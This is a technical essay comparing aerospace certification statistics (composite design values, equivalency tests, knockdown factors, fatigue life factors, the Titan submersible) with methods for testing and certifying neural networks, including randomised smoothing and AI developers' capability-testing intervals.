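An aircraft maker can avoid most of the problem by keeping to one computer and one version of its software and testing the network on that combination. A company that serves a model from several kinds of chip has to treat each kind as a separate source, much as the handbook gives each manufacturer its own mean. Overnight tests may also miss effects that appear only when the servers are busy.

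### Groups of related test items

When the network is frozen and the hardware fixed, the remaining equivalent of a batch is a group of related test items, such as frames from one landing or questions about one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating standard errors by group, and reports that on some popular language-model tests these were more than three times as large as the usual ones. Because the required sample size grows with the square of the standard error, such a test is only as precise as one with less than a ninth as many independent questions.

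*HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes statistical models that work like the batch model but with more levels of grouping, such as a question within a subject within a test. Each level has its own term, and the models can be used even when each test has only a few results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The sampling of questions adds uncertainty only to the second. A certifying authority has to account for that uncertainty, for the same reason that an engineer can't treat the tested batches as the only ones that matter.

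The sample-size rule shows how much this affects a runway detector. Suppose a developer has 10,000 frames from 20 landings, or 500 frames per landing, and that ρ is 0.3. The frames are worth

10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.3) = 10,000 / 150.7 ≈ 66 independent frames.

The distribution-free bound requires 29 independent results for 90 percent content and 299 for 99 percent, both with 95 percent confidence. If the network makes no errors on the 10,000 frames, the developer can claim 90 percent content but not 99 percent. More frames from the same 20 landings would hardly help, because those landings count as at most 20/0.3, or 67, independent frames. The 99 percent claim would require 91 landings with 500 frames each.

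A simple model of the errors gives the same answer. Suppose that glare affects 3.3 percent of landings, that the network fails on 31 percent of the frames in those landings, and that it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 percent and ρ is 0.3. The chance that none of 20 landings has glare is 0.967²⁰, or about 51 percent. A developer who tested this network on 20 landings would see 10,000 correct frames about half the time, so a perfect score is very weak evidence of a failure rate below 1 percent.

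The weak point in the calculation is ρ. The 90 percent claim is fairly safe because it holds for any ρ up to about 0.69, but the 99 percent claim would need a ρ below 0.065. A test without failures can't provide an estimate of ρ, because ρ describes how failures cluster. The developer would have to estimate it from something measured on every frame, such as the error in pixels, or from an earlier network that did fail. If neither is available, the handbook's planning value of 1/2 is a reasonable substitute, which makes the 10,000 frames equivalent to about 40 independent ones.

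By the same arithmetic, Xwing's 3,488 certification images from nine flights would be equivalent to about 30 independent images at ρ = 0.3, which is just enough for the 90 percent claim.

### How a new factory inherits design values

A full set of design values takes hundreds of coupons to establish, so manufacturers share the values. Clarkson (2012), in *Hexcel 8552S AS4 Plain Weave Fabric Qualification Statistical Analysis Report*, explains that another fabricator may be able to use the published values if it shows that it can reproduce the original properties. The fabricator must buy the material to the named specification, which also controls the raw materials and the machines that make them. The fabricator and its certifying authority must agree that the test plan is adequate.

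Tomblin, Ng and Raju (2001), in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems*, set out the procedure for the FAA. They allow it only for limited changes:

- the same material and process at another site, or an equivalent process at another company;
- a slightly different process, such as a new heating rate or a higher cure pressure;
- a minor change to the ingredients or how the supplier makes them.

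A new fibre, resin or weave does not qualify, and neither in general does a lower cure pressure.

For each strength property, the new factory tests at least eight coupons from two separate cure cycles. The material has to pass two limits, calculated from the original mean x̄ and standard deviation s:

average of the new coupons ≥ x̄ − 0.679·s,

weakest new coupon ≥ x̄ − 2.700·s.

These multipliers are for eight coupons. With them, unchanged material has a 5 percent chance of failing the test, split equally between the two limits. The limit on the weakest coupon helps detect greater scatter, which an average can hide. For stiffness, engineers also reject an average that is too high.

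In one worked example, the original compressive strength had a mean of 58.8 ksi and a standard deviation of 4.56 ksi. Nine new coupons averaged 51.8 ksi, and the weakest broke at 47.4 ksi. With the multipliers for nine coupons, the minimums are 55.8 ksi for the average and 46.3 ksi for the weakest coupon. The material did not pass because its average was too low, although every coupon met the individual minimum.

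The factory may retest a failed property once. Unchanged material then has to fail twice to be rejected, which reduces its chance of rejection from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The retest also makes weakened material more likely to pass. If scatter stays the same and coupons are independent, the chances of passing are roughly as follows.

| True drop in average strength | Passes the first test | Passes with one retest |
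|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.75% |
| Half a standard deviation | 66% | 88% |
| One standard deviation | 17% | 31% |

For the material in the example, half a standard deviation is about 4 percent of its strength. If a design value lay exactly at the tenth percentile of the original material, even this small difference would put 22 percent of the weaker material below it. Real design values usually lie below the tenth percentile, so the share would usually be smaller.

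Tomblin and colleagues point out that the limits apply only if differences between batches are insignificant. In their own example, coupons from the second cure cycle averaged about 4 ksi more than those from the first, which gives some reason to doubt that differences between cure cycles are insignificant. They also warn that a more skilful laboratory can hide a real loss of strength by preparing better coupons. A change in labelling rules between two tests could similarly hide a real loss of performance in a network.

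Eight coupons per property would be poor evidence on their own, so the factory also measures resin content, fibre weight and the temperature at which the resin softens, and compares chemical fingerprints of the old and new material. An unexplained extra peak in a fingerprint can be enough to reject the new material. The small strength test is a check on a material that engineers already have strong reasons to think is the same as the old one.

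### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

The usual statistical test assumes that nothing has changed unless the data provide evidence otherwise. A small or noisy test rarely produces that evidence, so a company is more likely to pass if it tests less.

A material can pass a test for a change in strength even when the data don't rule out a sizable loss. One handbook example compares three batches with five made more than a year later. The average strengths are 393 and 383, and the test statistic is 1.0, well below the 2.45 needed for a significant difference. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss of strength is 10 ± 24, so the later material could be as much as 34 units weaker, or almost 9 percent. The interval is wide because strength varies between batches within each group and there are only eight batches in total.

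To demonstrate equivalence, an engineer decides in advance how large a loss would be acceptable and approves the change only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 percent, or about 20 units, the later batches would fail until the company tested more of them. Medical researchers use this approach to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

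The limits used for new factories belong to the first approach, because their designers fixed the chance of rejecting good material rather than the chance of accepting bad material. Eight new coupons that average 0.679 standard deviations below the original mean just pass, but the material's true average could plausibly be 1.26 standard deviations below that mean. Tomblin and colleagues therefore strongly recommend testing more coupons than the minimum, which makes the test better at detecting weak material without rejecting more good material.

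### Approving a retrained network

The FAA acknowledges that its demand for safety assurance for every retrained version limits how often a developer can update a network. It also wants future methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, which leaves room for less than a full requalification. It has not yet specified what a reduced requalification would involve.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices. A 2022 law lets it approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the agency's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer then needs no new application for updates that follow the plan. It may not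 release an update under the plan if the update fails the plan's tests, and it may need a new application for a change outside the plan.

A change control plan, like the rules for a new factory, defines the permitted changes and the pass criteria before anyone sees the results. The changes are harder to specify for networks. Materials engineers know from experience that a new resin is a major change and a slightly different heating rate is usually a minor one, but no comparable list exists for changes to training. A new random seed may barely affect performance on ordinary images but change it considerably on pixelated ones, and adding a few thousand training images could improve performance in fog while making it worse at dusk.

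### What a small test can show about a retrained network

A short test can find gross mistakes, such as a wrong image format or a faulty conversion of the network for the aircraft's computer. If only the hardware or software has changed, engineers can do a better test by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs number by number. Retraining changes the weights, so the outputs will differ, and engineers have to judge whether the differences matter.

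Showing that the average error rate has not risen takes thousands of images, so eight, the equivalent of the coupon test, would be far too few. Suppose the old network is wrong on 1 percent of images, and the authority requires 95 percent confidence that the error rate has risen by no more than half a percentage point. If the developer tests each network on its own set of images, each set needs about 4,900 independent images to give a new network with an unchanged error rate an 80 percent chance of passing. Testing both networks on the same images takes fewer, because only the images on which exactly one network is right affect the comparison. If these make up 1 percent of the images, about 2,500 images are enough.

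Two networks that are each wrong on 1 percent of images could fail on entirely different images, so an unchanged average does not mean unchanged behaviour. This matters if the rest of the system depends on the old pattern of failures, for instance through a monitor that switches the detector off in glare. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new network fails on fewer than one in a thousand of the images that the old one got right, the developer needs to test it on about 3,000 such images without a failure. The images have to be independent, so frames from a few dozen landings are not enough. The developer also has to repeat the test for each condition that matters, because results from clear weather do not show how the network performs in fog.

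Small losses can also accumulate over repeated updates. If each version may be half a percentage point worse than the one before, ten approved updates could raise the error rate from 1 percent to 6 percent without any of them breaking the rule. Materials engineers avoid this by comparing material from each new factory with the original database. Similarly, a developer can test every version against the first approved network, on images not used for training or for choosing between versions.

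## Knockdown factors for harsher conditions

A developer who retrains a network has to test it again in fog as well as in clear weather, and a materials laboratory faces a similar cost for every temperature and humidity. Engineers limit the cost by testing most thoroughly in one condition and measuring how far strength falls in harsher ones. The ratio is a knockdown factor:

F = strength in the harsher condition / strength in the reference condition.

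In the laminate example at the start, where heat and moisture took away a fifth of the strength, the factor was 0.8.

### Heat, moisture and damage

NCAMP, NIAR's materials centre, publishes the measurements from which engineers can calculate such factors. Its *MTM45-1/IM7-145gsm-32%RW Qualification Statistical Analysis Report* (2024) covers a carbon-fibre tape tested from −65 °F to 250 °F. For the "wet" tests, the laboratory first let the coupons absorb moisture. The table gives average strengths in ksi. The laminate has fibres running in four directions.

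| Property | Room temperature, dry | 250 °F, wet | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension along the fibres | 357.7 | 342.6 | 0.96 |
| Tension, laminate with a hole | 68.0 | 73.0 | 1.07 |
| Compression, laminate without a hole | 80.9 | 59.8 | 0.74 |
| Compression, laminate with a hole | 42.9 | 31.9 | 0.74 |
| Shear in the plane of the ply | 6.39 | 3.22 | 0.50 |

Heat and moisture soften the resin much more than the fibres. Tensile strength changes little because the fibres carry most of the load. Compressive and shear strength fall more, because the resin keeps the fibres from buckling in compression and carries much of the load in shear. Each property of a material therefore needs its own knockdown factor. A designer who applied the open-hole tension factor to shear would predict twice the actual hot-wet shear strength.

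The shear results also show the separate effects of heat and moisture. Strength fell from 6.39 to 5.01 ksi when the laboratory heated dry coupons to 200 °F, and to 4.09 ksi when the coupons were also wet. The decline is steady, but extrapolating it much beyond 250 °F would be unreliable because the wet resin loses its stiffness at about 317 °F.

Damage factors work the same way. At room temperature, a hole reduces the laminate's compressive strength from 80.9 to 42.9 ksi, a factor of 0.53. Coupons struck before the compression test averaged 36.8 ksi, a factor of 0.46. Designers have to assume some impact damage because a dropped tool can separate plies inside a panel while barely marking the surface. NCAMP gives only an average for strength after impact, so the factor of 0.46 has no associated content or confidence.

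A designer doesn't need a knockdown factor if a laboratory has tested enough coupons in the harsh condition. For example, the B-basis value for open-hole compression is 37.8 ksi at room temperature and 28.1 ksi at 250 °F wet, and NCAMP calculated the 28.1 ksi value from tests on hot, wet coupons. Factors are useful for applying a measured loss to a case with few or no tests, such as a different laminate.

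### Thin cylinders and a curve drawn under old tests

A thin cylinder under end-to-end compression, such as a rocket stage, can fail by buckling, in which the wall suddenly folds although the material has not broken. For a perfect metal cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t, theory puts the buckling stress at 0.605·E·t/r, where E is the stiffness of the metal. Real cylinders did much worse. Some buckled at a tenth of the predicted load, and nominally identical ones gave widely different results. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), the latest revision of a 1965 design guide known as SP-8007, multiplies the theoretical stress by

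γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−√(r/t)/16)), for r/t below 1,500.

The knockdown factor for a cylinder is 0.58 when the ratio of its radius to its wall thickness (r/t) is 100, 0.32 at 500 and 0.22 at 1,000. In theory, an aluminium cylinder with E = 70,000 MPa and r/t = 500 buckles at about 85 MPa. With the factor applied, the designer may assume only 27 MPa.

The curve is a lower envelope that runs beneath most of the results from about 200 compression tests between 1928 and 1960. An envelope is not a tolerance bound, because nobody can say what fraction of future cylinders it covers or with what confidence. It also tends to drop as more results come in, even if cylinders stay the same. Takano (2012), in *Statistical knockdown factors of buckling anisotropic cylinders under axial compression*, used a statistical method instead, deriving A-basis and B-basis values for the knockdown factor from more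 than 100 tests of cylinders whose stiffness depends on direction.

By 1950 theorists had traced most of the gap between predicted and measured buckling loads to small dents and waves in the cylinder wall. They could not yet calculate the effect for a real structure, so designers kept using envelopes. In 2007 NASA started a project to replace them. Hilburger reports in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies* that the old factors are typically too conservative for modern aerospace structures. Cylinders in careful tests commonly reach 70 to 90 percent of the theoretical load, according to NASA, while the old results reflect the workmanship of their time.

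Hilburger's review of the factors for cylinders with stiffening ribs raises doubts about the test data behind them. Two NASA publications from the late 1960s, which shared an author, recommended different factors, 0.75 and 0.65, because they drew on different sets of tests. The lowest ratio of measured to predicted buckling load that Hilburger lists, 0.68, comes from a test series with unexplained anomalies. In another series, some cylinders buckled at loads about 20 percent below those of very similar ones, also for unexplained reasons. Hilburger recommends excluding both series. The lowest results determine the envelope, so a badly run test can set the factor for every design that uses it.

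The tests could also lead to an unsafe factor. In some of them, the skin buckled between the ribs before the whole cylinder did. Cylinders that buckle this way are probably less sensitive to dents, so a factor based on them could overestimate the strength of other cylinders.

The project's new factors come from detailed computer models, which engineers checked by crushing eight cylinders 8 feet across and two full-size ones. In *Test and Analysis of Buckling-Critical Stiffened Metallic Launch Vehicle Cylinders*, Hilburger, Lindell and colleagues found several disagreements between the smaller tests and the models. They traced these to differences between the designed and built cylinders and to assumptions about the test machine, then refined the models. Agreement reached by refining models after a test is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made beforehand. The project also predicted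 the buckling load of a later cylinder without welds to within 2.5 percent, according to NASA's *Proving Management Skills on the Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor Project*. NASA has used the new factors on the core stage of its Space Launch System, saving mass and cost.

The new factors apply to a narrow range of designs. *On the Development of Shell Buckling Knockdown Factors* (Hilburger, 2018) assumes a metal cylinder 27.5 feet across, made of eight welded panels and supported by stiff rings. According to NASA, the old guide's advice on unstiffened composite cylinders was based on tests of only twelve, three made of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine of glass fibre and epoxy. *Buckling Design and Imperfection Sensitivity of Sandwich Composite Launch-Vehicle Shell Structures* (Schultz, Sleight and colleagues, 2016) estimates that revised factors could reduce the mass per unit area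 of many composite shells with a lightweight core by 4 to 19 percent.

An overly severe knockdown factor gives some protection against effects that nobody modelled, and relaxing it to a more accurate value removes that protection. Hilburger describes this as a risk of the project. This risk led the team to study other kinds of failure as well.

### Several harsh conditions at once

A damaged panel may also be hot and wet, so designers need a rule for combining factors. NASA's rule is to define each factor as the ratio between two successive calculations. If P₀ is the buckling load of a perfect cylinder, P₁ the load with dents, and P₂ the load with dents and uneven loading, then

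(P₁/P₀) × (P₂/P₁) = P₂/P₀.

The second factor measures the effect of uneven loading on a cylinder that already has dents. The effects of dents and uneven loading overlap. In studies that NASA cites, uneven loading alone reduced the buckling load by 3 to 5 percent, but by less than 1 percent once the model included the measured dents. A designer who multiplied factors measured separately for dents and uneven loading would partly count the same weakness twice.

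Multiplying knockdown factors is too cautious when their effects overlap, but other interactions can make it unsafe. NCAMP's data can be used to check this, because the laboratory tested laminates with a hole, with heat and moisture, and with both. For the laminate in the table, multiplying the separate factors gives a compressive strength of 31.7 ksi at 250 °F wet with a hole, close to the measured 31.9 ksi. For a laminate with most of its fibres running diagonally, the prediction of 27.8 ksi is 8 percent above the measured 25.7 ksi. For one with more fibres along the load, the prediction is 4 percent too low. Designers can tolerate errors of this size if they know about them, which requires testing some combinations.

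These examples suggest four requirements for a legitimate factor:

- **A known cause.** Engineers know which variable does the damage and can measure it, as they can temperature.
- **A steady trend.** Strength changes smoothly over the range of use. NCAMP withholds a recommended B-basis value if its trend from cold to hot disagrees with that of the averages.
- **A testable worst case.** The laboratory can reproduce the most severe condition that the part will meet, such as the hottest day on a black runway.
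- **A rule for combinations,** which engineers have checked against tests of several conditions together.

### What to multiply when the component is a network

A knockdown factor for a neural network should multiply its failure rate rather than its accuracy, and in harsher conditions the factor will be greater than 1. A factor of 0.98 reduces a part's strength by 2 percent, which its safety margin will often absorb. Applied to the accuracy of a network that is 99.9 percent accurate, the same factor lowers accuracy to 97.9 percent and so raises failures from 1 in 1,000 inputs to 21 in 1,000.

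The standard measurements for images come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 digital corruptions, each at five strengths, to the test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives approximate results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, averaged over the five strengths.

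| Images | Accuracy | Failure rate compared with clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 1 |
| Brightened | 68% | 1.3 times |
| Fog | 46% | 2.3 times |
| Out of focus | 39% | 2.6 times |
| Snow | 32% | 2.8 times |
| Random noise | 29% | 3.0 times |

The losses are large, but they were measured on only one network. On the benchmark's overall scale, where 100 is the corruption error of a 2012 network and lower is better, ResNet-50 scored 77. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, reported 34 for a much larger network trained by a different method. A factor taken from ResNet-50 would be far too severe for the newer network, just as factors from 1930s cylinders are too severe for modern cylinders.

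A knockdown factor derived from old networks could also be too lenient for a new network that handles the condition badly. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted images. The networks beat people on the distortions in their training data but did extremely badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help with uniform noise, although the two look similar to a person. The harmful condition can therefore be a particular kind of noise rather than noise in general, and which kind depends on the training data.

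The benchmark only partly meets the other requirements. Average accuracy usually falls steadily as a corruption gets stronger, as a factor requires. But the benchmark's fog is a digital overlay with five settings, while airports report fog as visibility in metres. Until someone measures how the two correspond, a factor for "fog, strength 3" cannot be applied to the fog on a particular morning. Combinations are even harder to cover, because fifteen corruptions at five strengths make 75 single conditions, 2,625 combinations of two corruptions and 56,875 of three, and no theory predicts the result for a pair from the results for each corruption alone.

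### When losses follow a line

Engineers could use a shared knockdown factor with more confidence if all networks lost performance predictably, and for a time the evidence suggested that they might. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones.

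*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern across many networks and kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data, after converting both with Φ⁻¹, the function that turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The points often fell close to a straight line. If this relationship holds, a developer can estimate a new network's accuracy in the harsher condition from its ordinary test score.

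Even a perfect line doesn't give one factor for all networks. Suppose that moving to the new data lowers the converted accuracy by 0.4.

| Accuracy on old data | Accuracy on new data | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.1% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 3.6 |

Harsher conditions multiply the failure rate by a larger factor for better networks. A factor measured on mediocre networks would therefore be too small for a network good enough to certify, and the developer would have to extrapolate the fitted line beyond most of the data.

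This relationship does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found that it was weak for some kinds of synthetic noise and for tissue slides from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found cases where networks with better scores on familiar data did worse on new data, and argued that earlier studies had missed such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of networks. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the relationship. In the Google experiment with 50 random seeds, the networks' ordinary scores could not predict how much they differed on pixelated images.

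### Randomised smoothing

One technique does give a network a margin with a proof behind it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate how much an image can change before the answer might change. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make a small set of copies of the image and add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Run the network on the copies and take the most common answer.
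2. Run the network on a larger, fresh set of noisy copies. From the share that give the same answer, calculate a lower confidence bound p on that answer's probability, using the Clopper–Pearson method.
3. If p is above one half, the answer is guaranteed for any change to the image smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16. The A-basis calculation also uses 2.326, because both calculations use the point that cuts off 1 percent of a normal distribution.

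In the proof, changing the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the network's answers can differ between them. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the images that get the answer from the rest. The answer's probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. This reaches one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(p). The probability can't fall further for any other network, so the guarantee holds however the network works.

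This is closer to a materials margin than any average loss under fog is, because it has a stated size and confidence. It also holds for changes that an attacker chooses. But the confidence applies to the random noise added to one image, so each new image needs its own calculation. Establishing p = 0.99 with 95 percent confidence takes 299 noisy copies that all give the same answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and 99.9 percent confidence. At 1,000 images a second, that would take 100 seconds per image, far too long for an aircraft on approach.

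Smoothing also lowers accuracy, since the network has to recognise very noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks were right on 67 percent of images with σ = 0.25 and on 44 percent with σ = 1, compared with about 76 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Their best network was both right and guaranteed to a radius of 0.5 on 49 percent of images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71 percent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

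The main limitation is that the margin is small. An ImageNet picture usually enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The guarantee doesn't cover fog, which alters nearly every pixel by many steps.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) extended smoothing to changes such as rotation, blur and brightness by randomising the change itself instead of the pixels. It guaranteed a correct answer for 30.4 percent of ImageNet images under any rotation of up to 30 degrees. This is the more promising route to a true environmental margin, but it requires a formula for the change, which is much harder to write for rain on a windscreen than for rotation. No form of smoothing shows that an answer is right, so a network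 can have a wide margin and still be wrong about a runway.

### Safety margins in AI developers' policies

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also use safety margins when testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model can pass such a test and then become dangerous through further training before the next one. Early policies therefore scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

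Anthropic also required a buffer, so that its tests would give warning while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The logic is sound, because the buffer is larger than the fourfold gap between tests. But choosing its size well requires knowing how steeply a dangerous capability rises with compute, and the policy did not base the figure on measurements of that relationship. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic instead called for informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round.

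Three companies facing much the same problem chose compute multiples of two, four and six. NASA's knockdown factors of 0.65 and 0.75 also differed, but each was a lower bound on results from cylinders tested to failure, so Hilburger could review the tests and identify which ones to distrust. The compute multiples are reasonable precautions, but nobody can review them in that way, and they are guesses about the size of the margin.

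### Where a factor is defensible

A knockdown factor is best suited to a frozen network with a fixed camera and a physical variable that an instrument can measure, such as light level, lens focus or visibility. The developer can state the worst permitted value, collect real images at that value, and switch the network off when conditions are worse. Testers should also cover the combinations of conditions that the operating domain allows, such as low sun in mist.

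A knockdown factor estimated from failures is imprecise. If a runway detector fails on 10 of 10,000 independent approaches in clear weather and on 20 of 2,000 in fog, the observed factor is 10, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 21. For materials, by comparison, the ratio of two average strengths has a standard error of about 2 percent with 18 coupons in each condition and 6 percent scatter.

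The developer can avoid the factor by calculating a bound for fog directly. Twenty failures in 2,000 approaches give a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.5 percent. Multiplying the clear-weather bound of 0.17 percent by 21 uses the same data but gives 3.6 percent, more than twice as high. NCAMP does the equivalent when it calculates a B-basis value from hot, wet coupons.

A factor would save testing only if the developer could reuse it where there are too few tests, such as at a second airport or for a retrained network. Reusing it at a second airport with the same camera and network is defensible if tests at several airports have given similar factors. For a retrained network, the old factor is mostly a guess, because retraining can change which conditions cause failures. A developer could support reusing it by measuring the factor on many networks trained the same way and using a tolerance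 bound on the results, as Takano did for cylinders, but that would take far more testing than testing the new network in fog.

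## Fatigue life and extrapolation to long service

A coupon in a strength test breaks within minutes, but a wing has to carry changing loads for decades. Engineers therefore test a full-size structure in the laboratory, applying the loads of a whole service life in much less time. Because full-size structures are expensive, engineers often test only one, so a claim about a whole fleet depends on a single wing surviving the test.

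### Why life scatters more than strength

Fatigue is damage that builds up under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Engineers describe the scatter in fatigue life with the Weibull distribution introduced earlier for strength, in which a larger shape parameter β means less scatter. The standard values of β for aircraft composites are 20 for strength and 1.25 for life. They come from work for the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter. Whitehead, Kan and colleagues (1986) developed that work into a method for the Navy and the FAA in *Certification Testing Methodology for Composite Structure*.

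For strength with a Weibull shape parameter of 20, the 90th percentile is only 17 percent above the 10th. Fatigue life varies much more, and with a shape parameter of 1.25 its 90th percentile is 12 times the 10th. The ratio is 2.2 for most metal structures, whose fatigue life has a shape parameter of about 4.

Life scatters so much because it is extremely sensitive to load. The two composite values together imply that life changes with the 16th power of the load (20/1.25 = 16), so a part 17 percent stronger than another lasts about 12 times as long under the same loads. The FAA report *Durability and Damage Tolerance Testing of a Beechcraft Starship Forward-Wing* (Tomblin and Seneviratne, 2017) also attributes the scatter to porosity, misaligned fibres, differences between batches and the several ways a laminate can fail.

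### The life factor

Under the Weibull distribution, the share of parts that survive for a time t is exp[−(t/α)^β]. Multiplying t by N multiplies the exponent by N^β. If 90 percent of wings survive one service life, the share that survives N lives is 0.9^(N^β). Testing one wing for N lives therefore gives as much evidence as testing N^β wings for one life each.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of wings would last one service life takes 28.4 successes, which rounds up to the 29 coupons needed for a distribution-free B-basis value. One wing tested for N service lives without failure counts as N^β successes, so a single wing is enough if it lasts 14.6 service lives when β is 1.25, or 2.3 when β is 4.

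The formula that Tomblin and Seneviratne give for the life factor is slightly different:

N_F = Γ(1 + 1/β) · [ (χ²/2n) / (−ln p) ]^(1/β).

Here n is the number of test articles, p is the content, and χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For one article and 90 percent content, the bracket equals 28.4. The gamma function Γ appears because the formula compares the design life with the mean life. This factor reduces the results to 13.558 lives for composites and 2.093 for metals. The figure for metals matches the long-standing practice of testing metal aircraft for two lives.

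This correction makes the test a little too lenient if the laboratory stops after 13.6 lives without a failure. A design that just falls short of the 90 percent target would have a 6.5 percent chance of passing, compared with the intended 5 percent. For metals tested to 2.093 lives, the chance is 13 percent.

Testing five composite wings instead of one would reduce the life factor only from 13.6 to 9.1. To cover 99 percent of wings, a single test wing would have to last 89 design lifetimes.

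Testing one wing is enough only because the shape parameter, which describes how much fatigue lives vary, is estimated separately, usually from many small specimens tested at several load levels. The wing test then gives a rough estimate of how long such wings last. If the lives of full-size wings vary more than those of the specimens, the stated confidence is too high.

### Testing at a higher load

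Nobody wants to test a wing for 13.6 service lives, so engineers raise the loads instead. Strength also follows a Weibull distribution, and raising the load by a factor F multiplies the exponent in its formula by F^β_R, where β_R is the shape parameter for strength. Testing for N lives multiplies the exponent for life by N^β_L, where β_L is the shape parameter for life. The combined method treats the two as interchangeable and requires

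F^β_R · N^β_L = N_F^β_L, so F = (N_F/N)^(β_L/β_R).

With shape parameters of 20 and 1.25, the exponent is 1.25/20, or 1/16, so a test of one lifetime needs a load enhancement factor F of 13.558^(1/16), or 1.177.

| Length of test, in service lives | Increase in load |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% |
| 1.5 | 14.8% |
| 2 | 12.7% |
| 3 | 9.9% |
| 13.6 | None |

*Load-Life-Damage Hybrid Approach for Substantiation of Composite Aircraft Structures*, an earlier paper by Seneviratne and Tomblin, describes current practice as testing at loads raised by 15 percent for one and a half lifetimes. Most programmes still use the factors from the F/A-18 work, although newer composites show less scatter. With a shape parameter of 2 for fatigue life, for example, the life factor falls from 13.6 to 4.7.

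Damage reduces the scatter further, because a dent or hole fixes where the part will fail. In tests of damaged specimens, the life shape rose from about 2.4 for barely visible damage to 3.3 for large damage. This makes it possible to shorten tests in which engineers damage the structure partway through. In one example, the undamaged structure needs three lives at a 3.3 percent load increase. After two lives, engineers strike it hard enough to cause large damage. A complete test with large damage would take 2.5 lives at a 1.4 percent increase. A third of the requirement remains, so the test continues for a third of 2.5 lives, or 0.83.

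The two researchers tried the approach on forward wings from the Beechcraft Starship, an all-composite business aircraft. One wing with visible damage to its rear spar completed two service lives and then passed the strength test.

Raising the load to shorten a test is valid only if the higher load causes the same kind of damage sooner. An earlier FAA report by the same researchers, *Determining the Fatigue Life of Composite Aircraft Structures* (2011), warns against applying the factors in a way that changes how the structure fails. In the Starship tests, the researchers kept the original ratio of minimum to maximum load when they raised the loads. Wings that combine composite and metal are harder to test because occasional heavy loads speed up damage in composites but can slow crack growth in metal.

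### The Titan submersible

OceanGate used its submersible Titan repeatedly without this kind of evidence for its carbon-fibre composite hull. The hull imploded on 18 June 2023 on the way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) blamed an inadequate engineering process. According to FOX 13 News' *NTSB releases final report on Titan submersible implosion*, investigators found that the layers of the hull began to separate after dive 80, the damage grew after dive 82, and the hull buckled on dive 88.

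OceanGate had not verified the hull's strength or service life, so it did not know how many dives to that depth the hull could safely make. According to Fortune (2024), an NTSB engineer testified that the carbon fibre contained wrinkles, pores and voids. Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB, 2026) found that nobody had checked whether the finished cylinder had the properties assumed in the design.

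If the fatigue lives of hulls like Titan's scattered as much as those of aircraft composites, a company planning 50 dives would have had to put an identical hull through about 680 simulated dives to satisfy the life factor. It could instead have made 50 simulated dives at 18 percent higher pressure, provided the extra pressure did not change how the hull failed. Nobody knows the true scatter for such thick cylinders, so these numbers could be too low.

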